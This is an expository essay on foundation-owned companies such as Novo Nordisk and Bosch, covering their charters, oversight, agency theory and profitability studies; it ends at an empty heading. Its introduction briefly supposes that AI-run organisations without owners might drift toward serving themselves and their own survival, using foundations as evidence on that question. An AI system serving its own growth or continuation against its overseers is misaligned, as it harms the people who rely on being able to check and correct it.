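# Foundation-owned companies such as Novo Nordisk and Bosch as tests of ownerless control

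## What a foundation-owned company is

A foundation-owned company is a business in which an industrial foundation holds a controlling stake. An industrial foundation, also called an enterprise foundation or a commercial foundation, is a non-profit body with no owners or members, and the company it controls is usually the one its founder built. Examples include Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity medicines, the brewer Carlsberg, and the shipping company A. P. Møller-Maersk. Bosch, the German engineering group, has a similar arrangement under a different legal structure. *Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022) limits the term to foundations that own companies, which excludes the many charities that companies set up to handle their corporate giving.

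In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote the directors out, or sell to a buyer who will. The directors of an industrial foundation generally face neither threat, and they earn no more when the company does well. Most studies find foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others, although standard economic theory predicts that directors in this position will waste money or enrich themselves. This evidence is also relevant to a newer worry, that organisations run by AI would come to serve themselves if no owner could check them.

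### How a founder gives a company away

Typically, an entrepreneur nearing the end of a working life sets up a foundation and gives it a controlling block of shares, often all of them, instead of leaving the company to heirs or selling it to investors (Hansmann and Thomsen 2018, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*). In Denmark the gift must be irrevocable. Founders may sit on the board, but under the Danish act on these foundations, a founder and close relatives may not form a majority without the authorities' consent (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*). Founders also cannot keep a veto over later changes to the foundation's purpose (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen 2024, *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe*).

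From then on, the charter replaces the founder as the authority over the foundation. It is binding and sets out the foundation's purpose and how its board must work. Danish law requires it to cover the purpose, the number of board members, how they are chosen and how profits are used. The board needs official approval to change the purpose. The prevailing view among Danish scholars is that approval should be given only when the old purpose has become impossible or seriously inappropriate to pursue, though Ørberg and colleagues note that others think good reasons are enough.

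The founder picks the foundation's first board. After that, most boards choose their own new members, so control passes from one group of directors to the next without an outside vote. The board casts the foundation's votes at the company's general meeting, directly or through a holding company, and so decides who sits on the company's board. Two Danish rules are meant to keep the company's managers from helping to choose the people who judge their work. Managers of a subsidiary may not appoint members of the foundation's board, and an executive of a subsidiary may not chair that board unless the authority makes an exception.

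Foundation directors receive a fixed fee and no share options. Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundations controlling listed companies pay their directors about a third of what directors of listed companies earn. Danish law also limits the fee to what is customary for the work. These rules reflect the non-distribution constraint, which bars those who control any non-profit from paying its surplus to themselves.

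The foundation receives dividends in proportion to its shareholding. The foundation's board can give this money away in grants, hold it in reserve, or invest it in the company or other businesses. The company keeps any profit it does not distribute, and the foundation's board can influence how that profit is used only through the foundation's shareholder votes.

Foundation boards usually appoint their own members, but there are exceptions. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. Hansmann and Thomsen call this an extreme case. Other foundations' charters may reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder or let an independent organisation fill one or more seats. Hansmann and Thomsen estimate that around half of Danish industrial foundations no longer have any member of the founder's family on the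 board.

### Novo Nordisk and Bosch

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that controls Novo Nordisk with a minority of its shares. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* puts its stake at 28.1 per cent of the shares and 77.3 per cent of the votes. The two percentages differ because Novo Nordisk has two classes of share, and an A share carries ten times the votes of a B share of the same nominal value, according to the company's *Corporate governance* page. In November 2024 the A shares made up 24.07 per cent of the capital and therefore carried 76.02 per cent of the votes. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares and a few of the B shares, and the rest of the B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York.

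Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* require the board to block any sale of the A shares. The foundation may give up control only in a share issue or a merger, and only if the board thinks this necessary to keep the companies internationally competitive. The decision needs the regulator's consent and two-thirds of the board's votes. The articles provide for six to twelve board members, who serve one-year terms and may stand again. A new member needs two-thirds of the votes to join. Employees of the group also elect representatives to the board, but these take no part in nominating the other members. Members must leave at 75, and the foundation's *Board Competency Profile* sets twelve years as the longest anyone should serve.

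At Novo, the same board controls both the votes and the money. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, the foundation's board acts as the general meeting of Novo Holdings, elects its directors, and decides on the grants that Novo Holdings' dividends pay for. Grants and philanthropic investments came to DKK 11.8 billion in 2025. Not all of this money depends on medicines, since about half of Novo Holdings' results over the past ten years have come from its other investments.

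Bosch separates capital from voting rights. The charitable Robert Bosch Stiftung holds 94 per cent of the capital, a company owned by the Bosch family holds 5 per cent and Bosch itself holds 1 per cent (Bosch, 2026). A trust company, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, has 93 per cent of the votes and the family has 7 per cent. In *The Bosch Constitution*, the Stiftung explains that it transferred its voting rights to the trust company to separate business from philanthropy. It is funded by its dividends, which paid for €195 million of funding in 2025, and has no influence over the company's strategy. Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020) reported that when the family moved its stake to non-profit bodies, it kept roughly 7 per cent of the votes but only 0.001 per cent of the capital.

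Robert Bosch's will gives the trust company its mandate to safeguard the firm's long-term existence and, above all, its financial independence. The trust company's partners are senior figures in German business. According to Bosch, Alexander Birken of the retailer Otto Group replaced Gerd Chrzanowski in April 2026, who left because the Schwarz Group, which he runs, had begun to overlap with Bosch's own business. The practice of handing the company to trusted outsiders goes back to 1921, when, according to the German family-business institute WIFU, Robert Bosch made seven men he trusted partners in an asset-management company. After his death in 1942, they served as his executors and had thirty years to draw up a constitution for the firm.

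The Stiftung is legally a limited company, so it has shareholders, but holding its shares is more like holding an office than owning property. Under Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Gesellschaftsvertrag* (2020), its articles of association, a shareholder's heirs must hand over the shares whenever the Stiftung asks, and nobody may pledge them as security. Bosch therefore belongs with the Danish companies despite its different legal structure.

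### Who can still step in

In Denmark, the main outside check is the Danish Business Authority, a government agency that monitors whether a foundation follows the law and its own charter. It can demand information, order a board to correct a breach, and appoint investigators at the foundation's expense. It can also reduce excessive fees and fill a board seat when the charter's procedure fails. Boards need the agency's consent for decisions that could endanger the foundation's existence or its compliance with the charter. Foundations must also publish audited accounts, with details of managers' pay and dealings with related parties.

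Hansmann and Thomsen write that the Danish regulator cannot intervene in business decisions and can replace board members only for gross violations, which do not include inefficient management or low profits. They knew of only one recent case, which involved a foundation whose creators meant to evade their creditors. The wording of the act is somewhat broader. The version that Retsinformation published in March 2025 allows the regulator to remove a member who has gone bankrupt, committed an unworthy act, become too ill to serve or "shown himself unsuitable" (a rough translation from the Danish). A bold regulator might stretch that last provision to cover a board that ruined a good company, but nothing in Hansmann and Thomsen's account suggests that this has happened.

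Outsiders have little recourse in the courts. A foundation's board, the authority, the founder and anyone given a special interest by the charter can sue over a breach of duty. Beneficiaries generally cannot, so a hospital that thinks the foundation should give more has no case. Minority shareholders of a listed company such as Novo Nordisk can put proposals to its general meeting, ask questions there and sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the foundation.

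Hansmann and Thomsen point out that Danish law does not require an industrial foundation to have a charitable purpose or to give away any of the company's earnings. Ørberg and colleagues describe a duty that sounds stricter, under which a board must by default spend the foundation's annual income on its purpose or carry out the purpose through the foundation's own operations, and the authority may intervene if it does too little. The two accounts are compatible because the duty sets no percentage and does not cover the foundation's assets, and the board may save for some years where the purpose calls for it. If the purpose includes the company, supporting the company can presumably satisfy the duty. Profit that the company retains is also not yet the foundation's income.

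### Where the form is common and where it is rare

Denmark is the centre of foundation ownership. When Hansmann and Thomsen wrote, industrial foundations controlled a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies and 70 per cent of the value of its stock market. Four years later, Thomsen and Kavadis put the market share at "about half" in one passage and at 40 per cent in another. The estimates probably differ in method, and a few very large companies dominate the total, so it seems wise to treat any single figure as approximate.

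There is no comparable total for Germany. Thomsen and Kavadis name Bosch, the media group Bertelsmann, the optics maker Carl Zeiss and the car-parts supplier Mahle among their examples, but their figures for foundation-owned companies' shares of national stock markets do not include Germany. Those shares range from 30 per cent in Austria and 20 per cent in Sweden to 5 per cent in India and Switzerland. A measure based on market value would leave out Bosch anyway, because it is not listed on any exchange.

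Taxes partly explain why foundation-owned companies are common in Denmark. Until 1987, founders who gave their shares to a foundation avoided Danish inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes. Thomsen and Kavadis also point to reliable courts, which a body without owners depends on more than most, and a law that lets foundations own companies with few restrictions. They are less confident about social trust as an explanation, since foundation ownership is rare in Finland, where trust is also high. Dutch managers have often used foundations to entrench their own control, whereas most Danish foundations began as donations by private owners who are now long dead. Danish companies are therefore better for studying the long-term effects of ownerless control.

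Industrial foundations were common in the United States until a 1969 tax law made them rare by barring private foundations from holding more than 20 per cent of the voting shares in any business corporation. The best-known remaining example is the Milton Hershey School Trust, which has held most of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey for nearly a century. Many American non-profit hospital groups have a similar structure, in which a foundation controls commercially run subsidiaries, but the 1969 rule does not apply to them.

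### Ownerless control, drift and the purpose of the company

Ownerless control means control by people who have no claim on the profits and whom no owner can remove. Such people do not fit easily into ordinary legal categories. For example, anti-money-laundering rules require every Danish foundation to register its "beneficial owners", and the act counts the board among them, although the board owns nothing.

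The fear about ownerless control is drift, a lasting shift of resources and decisions away from an organisation's stated purpose and towards its own growth, its survival or its insiders. Researchers mostly look for the effects in company accounts and share prices. Return on assets (ROA) is a company's operating profit for the year divided by its total assets. Tobin's q is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the book value of its assets. A high q means investors think the company is worth more than its books show. The payout ratio is the fraction of profit a company pays to its shareholders.

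The charters make it much harder to treat a low payout ratio as a sign of drift, with a board hoarding money inside the organisation it runs. Hansmann and Thomsen quote a typical charter, that of the Hempel Foundation, which controls the Danish paint maker Hempel. The foundation's purpose is to secure the economic basis for the continuation and development of the Hempel companies. It gives to charity out of profits, and only "in so far as this purpose is fulfilled". Novo Nordisk's foundation also puts a stable basis for the companies first and medical research second. Its charter obliges the board to build up reserves, partly so that the foundation can buy into future share issues and stay in control. Hansmann and Thomsen think founders want this, a company that outlives them as a monument, often with their name on it.

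So a board that refuses a generous takeover bid, keeps profits in the business and gives away little may be doing what the founder told it to do. If so, its self-preservation is not drift from the founder's purpose, even if it looks like drift from outside.

A board's decisions can still be criticized under its charter. The Hempel charter requires the companies to continue "on a sound business and economic basis", and a board that funded a hopeless subsidiary for decades, or grew the group at a loss, would be hard to defend. Novo's exit clause allows the foundation to give up control for the sake of the companies, so a board that kept control while the companies declined could not claim that the charter required it to. Moving from the first purpose to the second is difficult because somebody has to decide when the company is secure enough for the money to go elsewhere, and most charters leave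 the amount to the board.

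## What economic theory predicts when nobody owns the profits

The members of a foundation board decide when its company is secure and how much to give away after that, but none of the money is theirs. Economists have distrusted people in this position since at least 1776, when Adam Smith wrote that company directors would never watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means documented how far ownership and control had separated in large corporations. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) reports that Berle and Means thought the main danger was self-dealing, in which managers steer company money to themselves, and that they looked to the law to prevent it.

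Later economists put more faith in private remedies, such as pay that depends on results, and their approach became known as agency theory. The American economist Michael Jensen wrote several of its founding texts, and Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls his work on it the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. The theory's forecast for industrial foundations is gloomy.

### Four missing checks

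*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) starts with a principal who engages an agent to act for him and leaves some decisions to the agent. The arrangement is costly because the agent has aims of his own. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends to guarantee his good behaviour, and the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those best for the principal.

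If a manager owns a whole company, every dollar it spends on a grander office for him costs him a dollar. Once he sells 5 per cent of the shares, it costs him only 95 cents, and the cost to him keeps falling as his stake shrinks. Jensen and Meckling thought lost effort was probably a bigger problem than such perks, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to search for new ventures or learn about new technologies. A foundation director has no stake at all, so by the same logic a wasted dollar costs him no money, though it may hurt his conscience or reputation.

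In Jensen and Meckling's model, investors expect a founder who sells shares to waste more of the company's money, so they pay less for the shares and the founder bears the whole loss. He therefore has a reason to accept audits and other limits on his freedom. A founder who donates his shares receives no price for them, so he doesn't learn from it how much investors expect ownerless control to cost. Outside investors can still pay less for any shares that trade on an exchange.

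In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) explain why ordinary companies survive even though their managers own little of them. Their explanation depends on checks that are absent or much weaker when a foundation controls the company.

An ordinary company has residual claimants, usually its shareholders, who are entitled to whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. They gain from every saving, so they have a reason to press for low costs. A foundation receives dividends as other shareholders do, but it has no owners who become richer when the dividends rise.

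Foundation directors also have no performance pay and no shareholders who could remove them. The company's executives answer to the foundation's board, so the gap in accountability is at the top.

Finally, nobody can take over a foundation-owned company against the board's wishes. Fama and Jensen call the takeover market an "external court of last resort". A rival who thinks he could run a company better can offer to buy its shares or ask shareholders to vote for new directors. The threat of a takeover also gives outside directors a reason to oversee the company well, because their reputations suffer if they fail so badly that a bidder steps in. Reputation matters less to people near the end of their careers, and Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation directors were 64 on average, almost ten years older than directors of investor-owned companies.

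Fama and Jensen saw the self-appointing board as part of how non-profits make up for the missing takeover threat. Managers of a non-profit could collude with directors they had picked themselves, so these boards contain few insiders and approve their own new members. Board members are generally also large donors who serve without pay, which assures other donors that they take the work seriously. Industrial foundations also have self-appointing boards, but their directors are usually paid to oversee a fortune that someone else gave.

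Two years later, Fama and Jensen (1985) were less gloomy about investment. In *Organizational forms and investment decisions*, they concluded that the investment decisions of non-profits, like those of large listed companies, can be modelled as if they maximised value. They did not think this was generally true of partnerships or closely held companies. Agency theory therefore does not predict that every decision made without an owner will be bad. Jensen made a harsher forecast for investment in his later work on companies with more cash than they can use.

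### Too much cash

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns at least the cost of capital, which is the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. This cash should go to shareholders, but managers have reasons to keep it. A larger company gives them more power and usually higher pay, and growth creates new posts for subordinates they want to promote. A company that funds itself also avoids the scrutiny of lenders and investors.

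Competition limits this kind of waste, but only weakly in a business whose profits far exceed what it needs to keep going, so success can make the problem worse. Jensen thought debt was a better safeguard than a promise of high dividends, because managers can cut a dividend, but lenders can sue a company that misses its payments.

Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then demand fell. The industry needed to shrink, yet its existing reserves were earning high profits. The ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring, although the estimates he cites put the value gained from each dollar spent at anywhere from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office-equipment maker.

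Managers resist cuts that threaten their colleagues' careers. Jensen argued that it therefore often takes a crisis to make a company shrink, and that a takeover bid can create one. Three oil mergers brought shareholders gains of more than $17 billion. Phillips and Unocal cut spending and returned cash in response to takeover threats alone. A foundation that refuses to sell removes this source of pressure.

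However, the oil companies wasted money for years even though they had shareholders who could vote and sell their shares, which makes them weak evidence that ownerless control causes waste. If investor-owned companies often behave like this, foundation-owned companies could be just as wasteful and still match their profits.

### How waste can hide in the accounts

Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 a year and its cost of capital is 8 per cent. It has projects returning at least 8 per cent for only 40 of this profit. Its managers put the other 60 into projects that return 4 per cent for ever, or 2.4 a year. Discounted at 8 per cent, that income is worth 2.4 ÷ 0.08 = 30, so the managers have destroyed half of the 60 they invested.

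The loss barely shows in the accounts. If we leave out the good projects for simplicity, assets rise to 1,060 and profit to 102.4, so ROA falls from 10 to 9.7 per cent. The table continues the calculation with another 60 invested in equally poor projects every year. One column adds the good projects, assuming they earn 10 per cent.

| Years of waste | Value destroyed (simple total) | ROA without the good projects | ROA with the good projects |
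|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 300 | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| 40 | 1,200 | 5.8% | 7.1% |

After ten years, the company's overall return on assets, including the good projects, is still slightly above its cost of capital. It looks respectable because profits from the old business offset the poor return on the newer projects, much as existing reserves did for the oil companies.

A study of profitability would therefore be unlikely to detect a few years of bad investment, since companies' returns differ by far more than a third of a percentage point for other reasons. Several decades of bad investment would be much easier to detect. The Danish companies that Hansmann and Thomsen studied had been under foundation ownership for about four decades on average. If their boards had steadily wasted money on this scale, and investor-owned companies had not, the difference should be visible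 by now.

Other uses of the same money would affect ROA very differently. If the managers spent the 60 on higher salaries and better offices, profit would drop to 40 and ROA to 4 per cent at once. If they left it in the bank, ROA would fall to about 9.4 per cent, because interest does not normally count as operating profit. That is a larger fall than the bad projects caused, although money in the bank may lose little or no value.

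A high ROA can also hide the mistake of turning down worthwhile projects. A company that rejects a project costing 40 and earning 9 per cent gives up 5 of value, but its ROA stays slightly higher than if it had accepted. Foundation-owned companies may be especially prone to this because they are reluctant to raise money by issuing shares. Hansmann and Thomsen warn that such limits on funding could raise these companies' average returns even while they miss good investments.

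Tobin's q can reveal bad investment earlier, because share prices reflect what investors expect. If the company in the example had no debt and paid out its free cash flow, it would be worth 1,375, made up of 1,250 for the existing business and 125 for all future good projects. Investors who expected the waste to continue forever would subtract 375, so Tobin's q would be 1.0 instead of about 1.4 before ROA had changed. But this works only if investors can see the waste coming and the company has traded shares, so it would not work for Bosch.

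### Reasons to expect better

The non-distribution constraint weakens directors' reason to cheat as well as their reason to work hard. Henry Hansmann based his 1980 theory of non-profits on the weaker reason to cheat. If nobody is allowed to keep the savings from cutting corners, customers who cannot judge the quality of what they buy, such as a relative's nursing care, have less reason to worry that the seller will do so. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), Glaeser and Shleifer showed that even a completely selfish entrepreneur might choose non-profit status for this reason. By giving up some of his claim to future profits, he commits himself to weaker incentives, which protects customers, employees and donors from later exploitation.

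This argument is weak for foundation-owned companies because customers can judge beer and container shipping reasonably well without the help of a charter. Hansmann and Thomsen accept this and argue that the founder needs protection instead, because he cannot supervise anyone after his death. Directors have less reason to betray him if they cannot enrich themselves by selling the company or stripping its assets.

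The theory also predicts that a non-profit, though more trustworthy, will pay less attention to its costs. Without this drawback, we might expect every company to be a non-profit. So trust can explain why a founder would choose a foundation, but not why the company would then earn as much as its rivals. Hwang and Lund (2025) say in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that the leading theories fail to explain why businesses under non-profit control survive and even thrive.

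A more sceptical article, *Agents Without Principals*, disputes the premise that non-profits are different. It argues that organisations with and without owners have come to behave alike because they all depend on outside resources, imitate one another and have some slack. If so, similar profits would be weak evidence of whether ownerless control keeps people honest.

Another argument is that performance pay can do harm. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure, implies that a fixed wage can be better in such cases. For example, a chief executive with a bonus for this year's profit can raise that profit by cutting research or maintenance, and the damage may not appear until much later. Foundation directors have almost no such incentives.

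The outcome then depends on how directors use this freedom. The model assumes that they will do an adequate job without a reward. Fixed pay avoids undermining that willingness but doesn't create it, so it won't make a lazy director work harder.

Identity may motivate people who don't own the profits. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argue that people care about behaving as someone in their role should, and may work hard to do so. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that foundation directors come to see themselves as stand-ins for the founder, with a duty to keep his company successful. They also cite an experiment by Dijk and Holmén (2012), in which people acting for someone else behaved less selfishly when that person gave the income to charity instead of spending it on himself. The experiment fits foundations that make large grants, though a laboratory task is very different from running a shipping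 line for decades.

The Roman Catholic Church was the only donor-funded non-profit Fama and Jensen knew of that was not controlled by a board of important donors. They argued that priests' vows and specialised training partly make up for the missing board by tying the clergy's interests to the Church. But they also interpreted the lay councils of Protestant churches as a response to cases where such ties had failed and clergy had misused donations. Identifying with a role may therefore help protect an institution but not be enough on its own. Someone devoted to an institution can also want it to grow far beyond its purpose.

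Supporters of foundation ownership also argue that it lets companies be patient, because directors who need not fear a falling share price can back a project that will take fifteen years. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) adds that employees and suppliers may invest more in their relationship with a company when they expect its owner to stay. But a patient board and a complacent one can look the same for a long time, because both accept low current returns.

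### Where the two forecasts differ

Low payouts do not show which of these views is right. A self-serving board keeps profits for power, but a conscientious one may also keep them, either to obey its charter or to avoid issuing shares. *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms*, a study of hospitals, similarly notes that limited access to finance and conflicts of interest are fundamentally different explanations of how companies invest, but are hard to tell apart in the data.

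Large reserves are even harder to interpret, because weak oversight can go with less saving. *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations* compared American non-profits in states with strong and weak government oversight. Where oversight was weak, managers' pay followed donations more closely, and the organisations put a smaller share of donations into their endowments.

Acquisitions provide a better test. Jensen's theory predicts that managers with spare cash will buy companies that are not worth the price, particularly outside their own industry. Schröder and Thomsen use it to predict that a foundation-owned company's shares will do worse than others' when it announces an acquisition, after adjusting for market movements. They also predict that companies under charitable foundations will do worse than those under family foundations, whose beneficiaries have a personal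 interest in profits, and that unlisted companies will do worse than listed ones, which outside investors watch.

Danish law limits foundation directors' fees, so modest fees are weak evidence of restraint. The pay and perks of the company's executives are more informative. Long executive tenure could reflect either patience or neglect, so it is more useful to know whether the board replaces executives when results are persistently bad.

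A foundation-owned company with a strong brand or patent can afford waste for a long time, and it will stay independent if its foundation refuses all takeover bids. Its survival therefore does not prove that it is efficient, although Fama and Jensen argue that the organisations that last are those that supply what customers want at the lowest price.

| Outcome | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case | Same prediction? |
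|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability | Lower ROA and Tobin's q, though ROA may fall slowly | About equal to other companies, or higher in the long run | No |
| Payout | Low, because managers want to keep control of the money | Low, because the company needs its own funds to grow and stay independent | Yes |
| Cash and debt | Large reserves and little debt, unless managers spend the cash on poor projects | Large reserves and little debt, as protection against bad years | Yes, in most cases |
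| Acquisitions | Frequent, often outside the main business, and worth less than they cost | Selective, and at least as successful as other companies' | No |
| Insiders' pay | Generous pay and perks wherever the law permits | Modest fees for directors and no unusual perks for executives | No, but legal limits on fees make directors' pay a weak test |
| Replacement of managers | Rare, even after persistently poor results | Infrequent in normal times, but firm when results stay poor | Partly: both predict long tenure |
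| Survival | Decline under strong competition, but possibly long survival with a strong product | Long survival | Partly: both allow a company with a strong product to last |

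## Profitability compared with family and investor-owned companies

Agency theory predicts that foundation-owned companies earn less than their rivals, and a small group of researchers has been testing this since the 1990s. They usually use regressions to estimate how much return on assets (ROA) or Tobin's q differs between types of owner after controlling for factors such as size, industry and year. Some researchers also match each foundation-owned company with similar companies under other owners. Neither method can show on its own that ownership caused any difference it finds.

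### Danish companies, large and small

In 1996, Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School published an early comparison of companies from among Denmark's 300 largest non-financial firms, covering 1982 to 1992. His later review of the research, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), reports no significant difference between foundation-owned, family-owned and investor-owned companies in return on assets, sales growth or return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' capital). Foundation-owned companies had wider profit margins but sold less for each krone of assets. Their returns also varied less from year to year.

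Wide margins can be a sign of weak competition, which would let a wasteful company keep up with its rivals. In a 1999 follow-up, Thomsen tested and rejected this explanation, along with tax advantages and monitoring by creditors and minority shareholders. Companies did slightly better if the founder's family was still present in the foundation, but not by enough to account for the overall result. He also found that foundation-owned companies lost ground to others as they aged, which we would expect if boards slowly became complacent.

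A 2004 study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose covered, according to Thomsen, 171 companies listed in Copenhagen from 1996 to 1999. Foundations held a majority in 20 of them, and these performed as well as the others on return on assets, Tobin's q and risk-adjusted share returns. A sample of this size over four years could reveal only a large difference. Share returns also have a weakness that Tobin's q does not, because investors who expect waste pay less for the shares at the start and can then earn a normal return.

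These studies left out small companies. In 2014, Christa Børsting, Thomsen and colleagues reported less favourable results from a study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, which had a lower ROA than other companies on average. The large ones outperformed other large companies, but the small ones did worse than other small companies. Because large companies do most of the business, foundation-owned companies came out ahead when the average was weighted by size. Their earnings were also steadier, and the difference in returns disappeared after the researchers adjusted for risk.

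The weighted average is the better guide to what foundation ownership means for the Danish economy, but the unweighted average matters more for judging how ownerless control usually turns out, because each foundation is one trial. The small companies' weaker results therefore limit the claim that foundation-owned companies do as well as others. Their shortfall may arise partly because small companies under other owners include young, fast-growing ones, while a small foundation-owned company is more likely to be an old one that never grew. That would make the comparison unfair to small foundation-owned companies, but it would also mean that the large ones look good partly because past success made them large.

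### Scarce capital and slower growth

Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8 per cent a year between 2000 and 2012, compared with 6.7 per cent for other companies. Over twelve years, that difference would leave the faster-growing of two companies with equal initial sales about 24 per cent larger. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid acquisitions that would dilute their control and dislike borrowing to fund acquisitions.

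Slow growth makes equal profitability harder to interpret because it may reflect scarce capital, which Hansmann and Thomsen warn can raise average returns. A company that is too small could therefore still have a healthy ROA or Tobin's q.

A 2011 study by James Dzansi comes closer to measuring the return on new investment. It uses marginal q, the growth in a company's market value divided by the growth in its invested capital. A marginal q above one means each extra krona invested has added more than a krona of value. Thomsen reports that Dzansi compared 26 listed Swedish companies in which foundations held more than 20 per cent with other listed companies. The 26 did better than companies with many small shareholders, and about as well as those controlled by families or institutions.

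The high marginal q of foundation-owned companies counts against Jensen's prediction that managers without an effective owner will spend spare cash on poor projects. It doesn't rule out scarce capital as the reason for their profits, because a company that skips its less profitable projects for lack of money would also have a high marginal q. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies invest slightly more than others, which makes this explanation unlikely for large listed companies. It could still apply to smaller ones that cannot easily raise money.

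### A small shortfall in Germany

Markus Herrmann and Günter Franke published the first of two German comparisons in 2002, using a small sample from 1990 to 1992. Foundation-owned companies had a slightly higher return on assets than listed German companies, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other influences.

Franke's later and much larger study with Draheim, *Foundation owned firms* (2017), reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared 164 German companies with foundation owners to 757 others of similar size in the same industries, mostly family companies, between 2003 and 2012. The median return on assets was 6.7 per cent for the foundation group and 7.5 per cent for the others, but the gap was statistically significant only for companies owned by charitable foundations. Returns in the foundation group were also steadier, typically varying by 3.7 percentage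 points a year, compared with 4.8 for the others.

In most of Draheim and Franke's regressions, the shortfall in return on assets (ROA) is between 2 and 5 points, much larger than the gap between the medians. Part of this may come from how they adjusted for size, which relied on an estimate of how a company's ROA moves with its own revenue from year to year. ROA usually rises in a year of good sales because many costs are fixed, but this does not mean that large companies are normally more profitable than small ones. In the comparison group, the largest companies had the lowest ROA.

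Adjusting for company size matters because the median foundation-owned company had revenue of €151 million, against €109 million for the others. Draheim and Franke estimate that each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of revenue is associated with a return on assets (ROA) 5.1 percentage points lower, so the difference in median revenue would account for a reduction of 5.1 × ln(151 ÷ 109), or about 1.7 points. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since they also found a lower ROA for foundation-owned companies when they compared companies within the same size range.

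Draheim and Franke also calculated a Sharpe ratio for each company, which is its average ROA minus the interest rate on safe short-term loans, divided by the variation in its ROA. The medians were almost equal, at 1.06 for the foundation group and 1.09 for the others, and there was no significant difference in a regression that controlled directly for size. They concluded that foundation ownership weakens financial performance only slightly.

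Draheim and Franke also defined foundation ownership very broadly, including any company in which a foundation held at least 2 per cent of the votes or the capital. In 52 of their 164 companies, the foundation had less than half the votes. When they let the result vary with the foundation's voting share, their estimates implied the largest shortfall where the foundation had very few votes, a small advantage at around 60 per cent, and a shortfall of about 2.6 points where it had all the votes. Companies where the foundation has hardly any votes are not examples of ownerless control, so the average exaggerates the problem. The shortfall under complete control is more relevant, though it depends on the same doubtful adjustment for size.

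The sample included only solvent companies. Draheim and Franke expect that companies like those in the comparison group went bankrupt more often than foundation-owned ones, because young companies fail more often and foundation-owned companies carry less debt. If so, including the bankrupt companies would shrink the foundation-owned companies' shortfall.

Takeovers could also bias the comparison, though the direction is unclear. Investor-owned companies leave a sample when they are bought, while foundation-owned companies usually stay. If bidders mainly choose highly profitable companies, the investor-owned companies that remain will be weaker, and foundation-owned companies will look better than they should. If bidders mainly choose badly run companies, as Jensen expected, the bias runs the other way.

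### The international comparison

Most earlier research covered northern Europe. Schröder and Thomsen's July 2025 working paper covers 296 listed companies in around 40 countries, with 4,466 yearly observations between 2001 and 2020. In 97 of these companies, a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20 per cent of the votes. The rest were family-owned or investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. Schröder and Thomsen left out banks, utilities and companies whose foundations had links to government.

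They found that foundation-owned companies had an ROA 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than the others and a Tobin's q about 0.5 higher. These differences are large, given that the comparison companies averaged an ROA of 10 per cent and a q of 1.32. The paper's other estimates are much smaller.

| Measure | Estimated advantage of foundation-owned companies |
|---|---|
| ROA before depreciation, average | 2.4 to 2.8 points |
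| ROA before depreciation, median | about 1.5 points |
| ROA after depreciation, average | 0.3 to 0.6 points |
| Tobin's q, average | about 0.5 |
| Tobin's q, median | about 0.07 |

The main result uses profit before depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear of buildings and equipment. This measure favours companies that buy their machines over those that rent them, because rent reduces the profit and depreciation does not. When ROA is calculated from operating profit, as is usual, depreciation is deducted and the advantage falls to about half a percentage point or less. Schröder and Thomsen treat this as confirmation of their main result. It confirms that foundation-owned companies earned no less than others, but gives little support to the idea that they earned much more.

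The average advantage in q is also misleading about a typical company. It was 0.5 at the mean but 0.07 at the median, which suggests that a few very highly valued companies account for most of it. The median estimates do not control for industry, however, so they are not fully comparable with the averages. Many of the highly valued companies may be in medicine. The advantage was about 1.0 to 1.1 larger in healthcare, medical equipment and pharmaceuticals than in other industries, where it was 0.35 to 0.38.

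Schröder and Thomsen see this as support for Hansmann's theory about products whose quality customers cannot judge. However, regulators test medicines regardless of who owns the manufacturer. A few successful drug makers could also produce the same pattern in a sample with 97 foundation-owned companies.

Another problem is that the two groups have different mixes of countries. Denmark, India, Austria, Sweden and Germany supply about three-quarters of the observations on foundation-owned companies, while the United States and Japan supply nearly half of the comparison group. The main regressions control for legal tradition and economic growth but not for other national differences. If Japanese investors put a lower value on companies in general, for example, that would raise the apparent advantage of foundation ownership. Schröder and Thomsen say that matching companies by country as well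 as industry gives similar results, which answers much of this objection.

### Who pays for the research

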